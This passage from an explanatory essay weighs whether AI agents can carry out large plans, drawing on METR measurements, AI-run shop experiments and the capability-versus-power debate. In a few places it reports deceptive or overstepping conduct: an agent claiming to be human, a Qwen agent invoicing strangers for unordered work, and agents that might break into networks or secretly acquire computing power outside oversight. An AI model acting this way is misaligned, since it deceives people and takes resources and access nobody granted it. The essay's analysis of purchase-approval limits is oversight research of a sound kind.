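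METR's measurements also show rapid progress. Its main measure, the 50% time horizon, is the time a human expert needs for a task that an agent is expected to complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is METR's latest update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the trend continued for another year, the length would reach about ten working weeks.

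METR stresses that a time horizon measures a task's difficulty, so an agent with a horizon of a week cannot necessarily run a shop for a week. Most of METR's tasks are software problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier tasks. The November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

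Even on software tasks of similar length, an agent's results can vary widely. METR gives the example of tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. An agent running on GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes similar unevenness in the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

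A large plan also needs agents that succeed much more than half the time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with data from inside OpenAI and Google. An extrapolation from benchmark scores suggested that by September 2026, the best agents could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. This was 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for real work, about 12 minutes. As Naam discusses, the comparison would exaggerate the gap if some of the real tasks were impossible for anyone.

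These results weaken the inference that agents that fail at running a shop would also fail at larger plans, but they do not show that agents are good strategists. Whether a shop's failures are relevant to a larger task depends on what that task has in common with running a shop. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Task | When the result is clear | Opponents who adapt | Unrecorded local facts | Relevance of shop failures |
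|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | At once, if a computer checks the proof | None | None | Low |
| Breaking into the simulated network | At once | None in the test | Few | Low |
| Running a chain of cafés | After weeks or months | Some | Many | High |
| Entering a foreign market | After years | Many | Many | High |

### Capability and power

A capable agent may still be unable to carry out a large plan, because it also needs money, legal authority and people's cooperation. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the view that it is a separate, superintelligent species. They break intelligence down into "capability and power" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Roughly, capability is what a system can do, and power is its ability to change the world around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to remain mainly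 with people and organisations, even when AI is much more advanced.

dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, sees this distinction as the core of their disagreement with people who fear superintelligence. Those people expect more capable models to become more powerful almost inevitably. Narayanan and Kapoor think this depends on institutions, incentives and regulation. The Carnegie Endowment's summary of a podcast interview with Kapoor gives the same view, that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they have power in the real world.

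The San Francisco shop illustrates the difference between power and capability. If Andon Labs had cancelled Luna's credit card, Luna would have immediately lost most of its power, but its capability would not have changed.

People can also give an agent more power than it can handle. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000 before anyone knew whether it could run a shop. An owner might put an agent in charge of something much larger because it did well in a demonstration. In slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan warns against such inferences and points to a gap between capability and reliability. An AI system may pass the bar exam, for example, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. Similarly, Newsroom America reports that Kapoor was not surprised in November 2026 that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and that he welcomed METR's more creative tests.

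Critics think Narayanan and Kapoor underestimate AI's future effects. The LessWrong post *ai is not normal technology* argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has, though it grants that benchmarks can mislead and that organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where safety matters. Capability can also help an agent gain power. A profitable agent gives its owner a reason to trust it with a bigger budget, and an agent that can break into networks could gain access that nobody gave it.

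Agents' lack of power, as distinct from any lack of capability, is another reason to doubt that they will soon carry out large plans. Even an agent that ran a shop flawlessly would need people to sign contracts, lend it money and follow its instructions. But people can remove that obstacle whenever they choose, so it is weak evidence of what agents could do with more authority.

### Hiring people who know the place

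An agent does not have to know every local fact if it can hire people who do. Large organisations already work this way. The chief executive of a café chain does not know which kitchens have stoves, because local managers order the food. In this respect, a large business could suit a remote agent better than a small one, because the head of a chain mostly sets budgets and chooses managers, whereas Mona had to decide on eggs and gloves itself.

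But choosing the right people also takes local knowledge. The Next Web reports that Luna tried to hire a painter based in Afghanistan for the San Francisco shopfront, possibly because Luna got stuck near the top of an alphabetical menu of locations. Luna also offered some applicants jobs after a single phone call of five to 15 minutes. A longer interview might not have revealed that someone would be late for most of their shifts, but Luna could have asked for references.

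Delegation also requires trust, because an agent that cannot see the work has to decide whose reports to believe. Paying a second person to check the work helps only if the agent can trust that person too. The office shop's trouble with contracts, thieves and impostors is discouraging because an agent that works through others depends more on judging people than on setting prices.

Delay is another problem. Mona's baristas could answer a question within minutes, but in a large organisation the question might have to pass down through three managers and the answer back up through the same three. If each manager takes a day each way, the answer will arrive after six days, and a supplier may have withdrawn its offer by then.

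The planner also loses some control. Luna's employees put price tags on the goods against its instructions, which helped the shop. If the managers of 200 shops each ignored whatever seemed foolish to them, the business might do well, but they, rather than the agent, would increasingly set its strategy.

Adding more AI agents avoids some of these problems but does not provide local knowledge, because the new agents cannot see the kitchen either. They can still help with the volume of work. According to Lichtenberg, Petersson acknowledged that an agent is very good at a single task but becomes overwhelmed when people ask for a hundred things at once.

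Petersson has suggested a cautious way for large companies to find out what agents can do. A company would build a "shadow copy" of itself, let an AI run the copy alongside the real business, and see where the AI fails. This would show whether the agent forgets commitments or misses information in the company's records. It would be a poor test of how the agent handles opponents or slow feedback, because customers and rivals would respond only to the real company's decisions.

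### Accidents and unsupervised resources

Agents could cause accidents if they are bad at large plans, and could become hard to control if they are good at them. Anthropic raised both concerns in its 2025 report on the first phase of the office shop.

The company warned that strange accidents like Claudius's claim to be human could have cascading effects if many agents run on similar models and fail for similar reasons. Suppose 1,000 shops buy from one wholesaler, and each has a 1% chance each day of wrongly cancelling its order. If the failures are independent, the wholesaler loses about ten orders a day and can plan for that. If all the agents fail together, it loses every order about one day in a hundred and none on other days. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the wholesaler is much more likely to go bankrupt if the agents fail together.

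Owners may accept such risks early. Anthropic points out that businesses may adopt an imperfect AI manager if it matches human performance at a lower cost in some cases. An owner compares the agent's cost and mistakes with those of a human manager, and has little reason to consider the harm a supplier would suffer if many other owners chose the same model.

Anthropic warned that criminals could use competent agents to finance their activities. In the longer term, more intelligent and autonomous AI systems might themselves have reason to acquire resources without human oversight. Anthropic wrote that an AI able to improve itself and earn money without human help would be "a striking new actor in economic and political life".

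The fact that agents run shops badly is only limited reassurance about this risk, because a shop mainly tests whether an agent can earn money by selling things people want. An agent may have other ways to get money. The Qwen agent that invoiced strangers for work they had not ordered earned nothing, but it would have collected thousands of dollars if they had all paid. It needed only an email list, a payment account and nobody checking what it sent, not a coherent plan lasting months.

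Limits on an agent's power can reduce both risks. A rule that a person must approve every purchase above $500 can stop a foolish order as well as a secret attempt to buy computing power. The rule works only if the reviewer understands what the purchase is for, and without a limit on total spending, the agent can still spend a lot through many small purchases. Approval also takes time, so an owner whose competitors let their agents spend freely will be under pressure to raise the $500 threshold.
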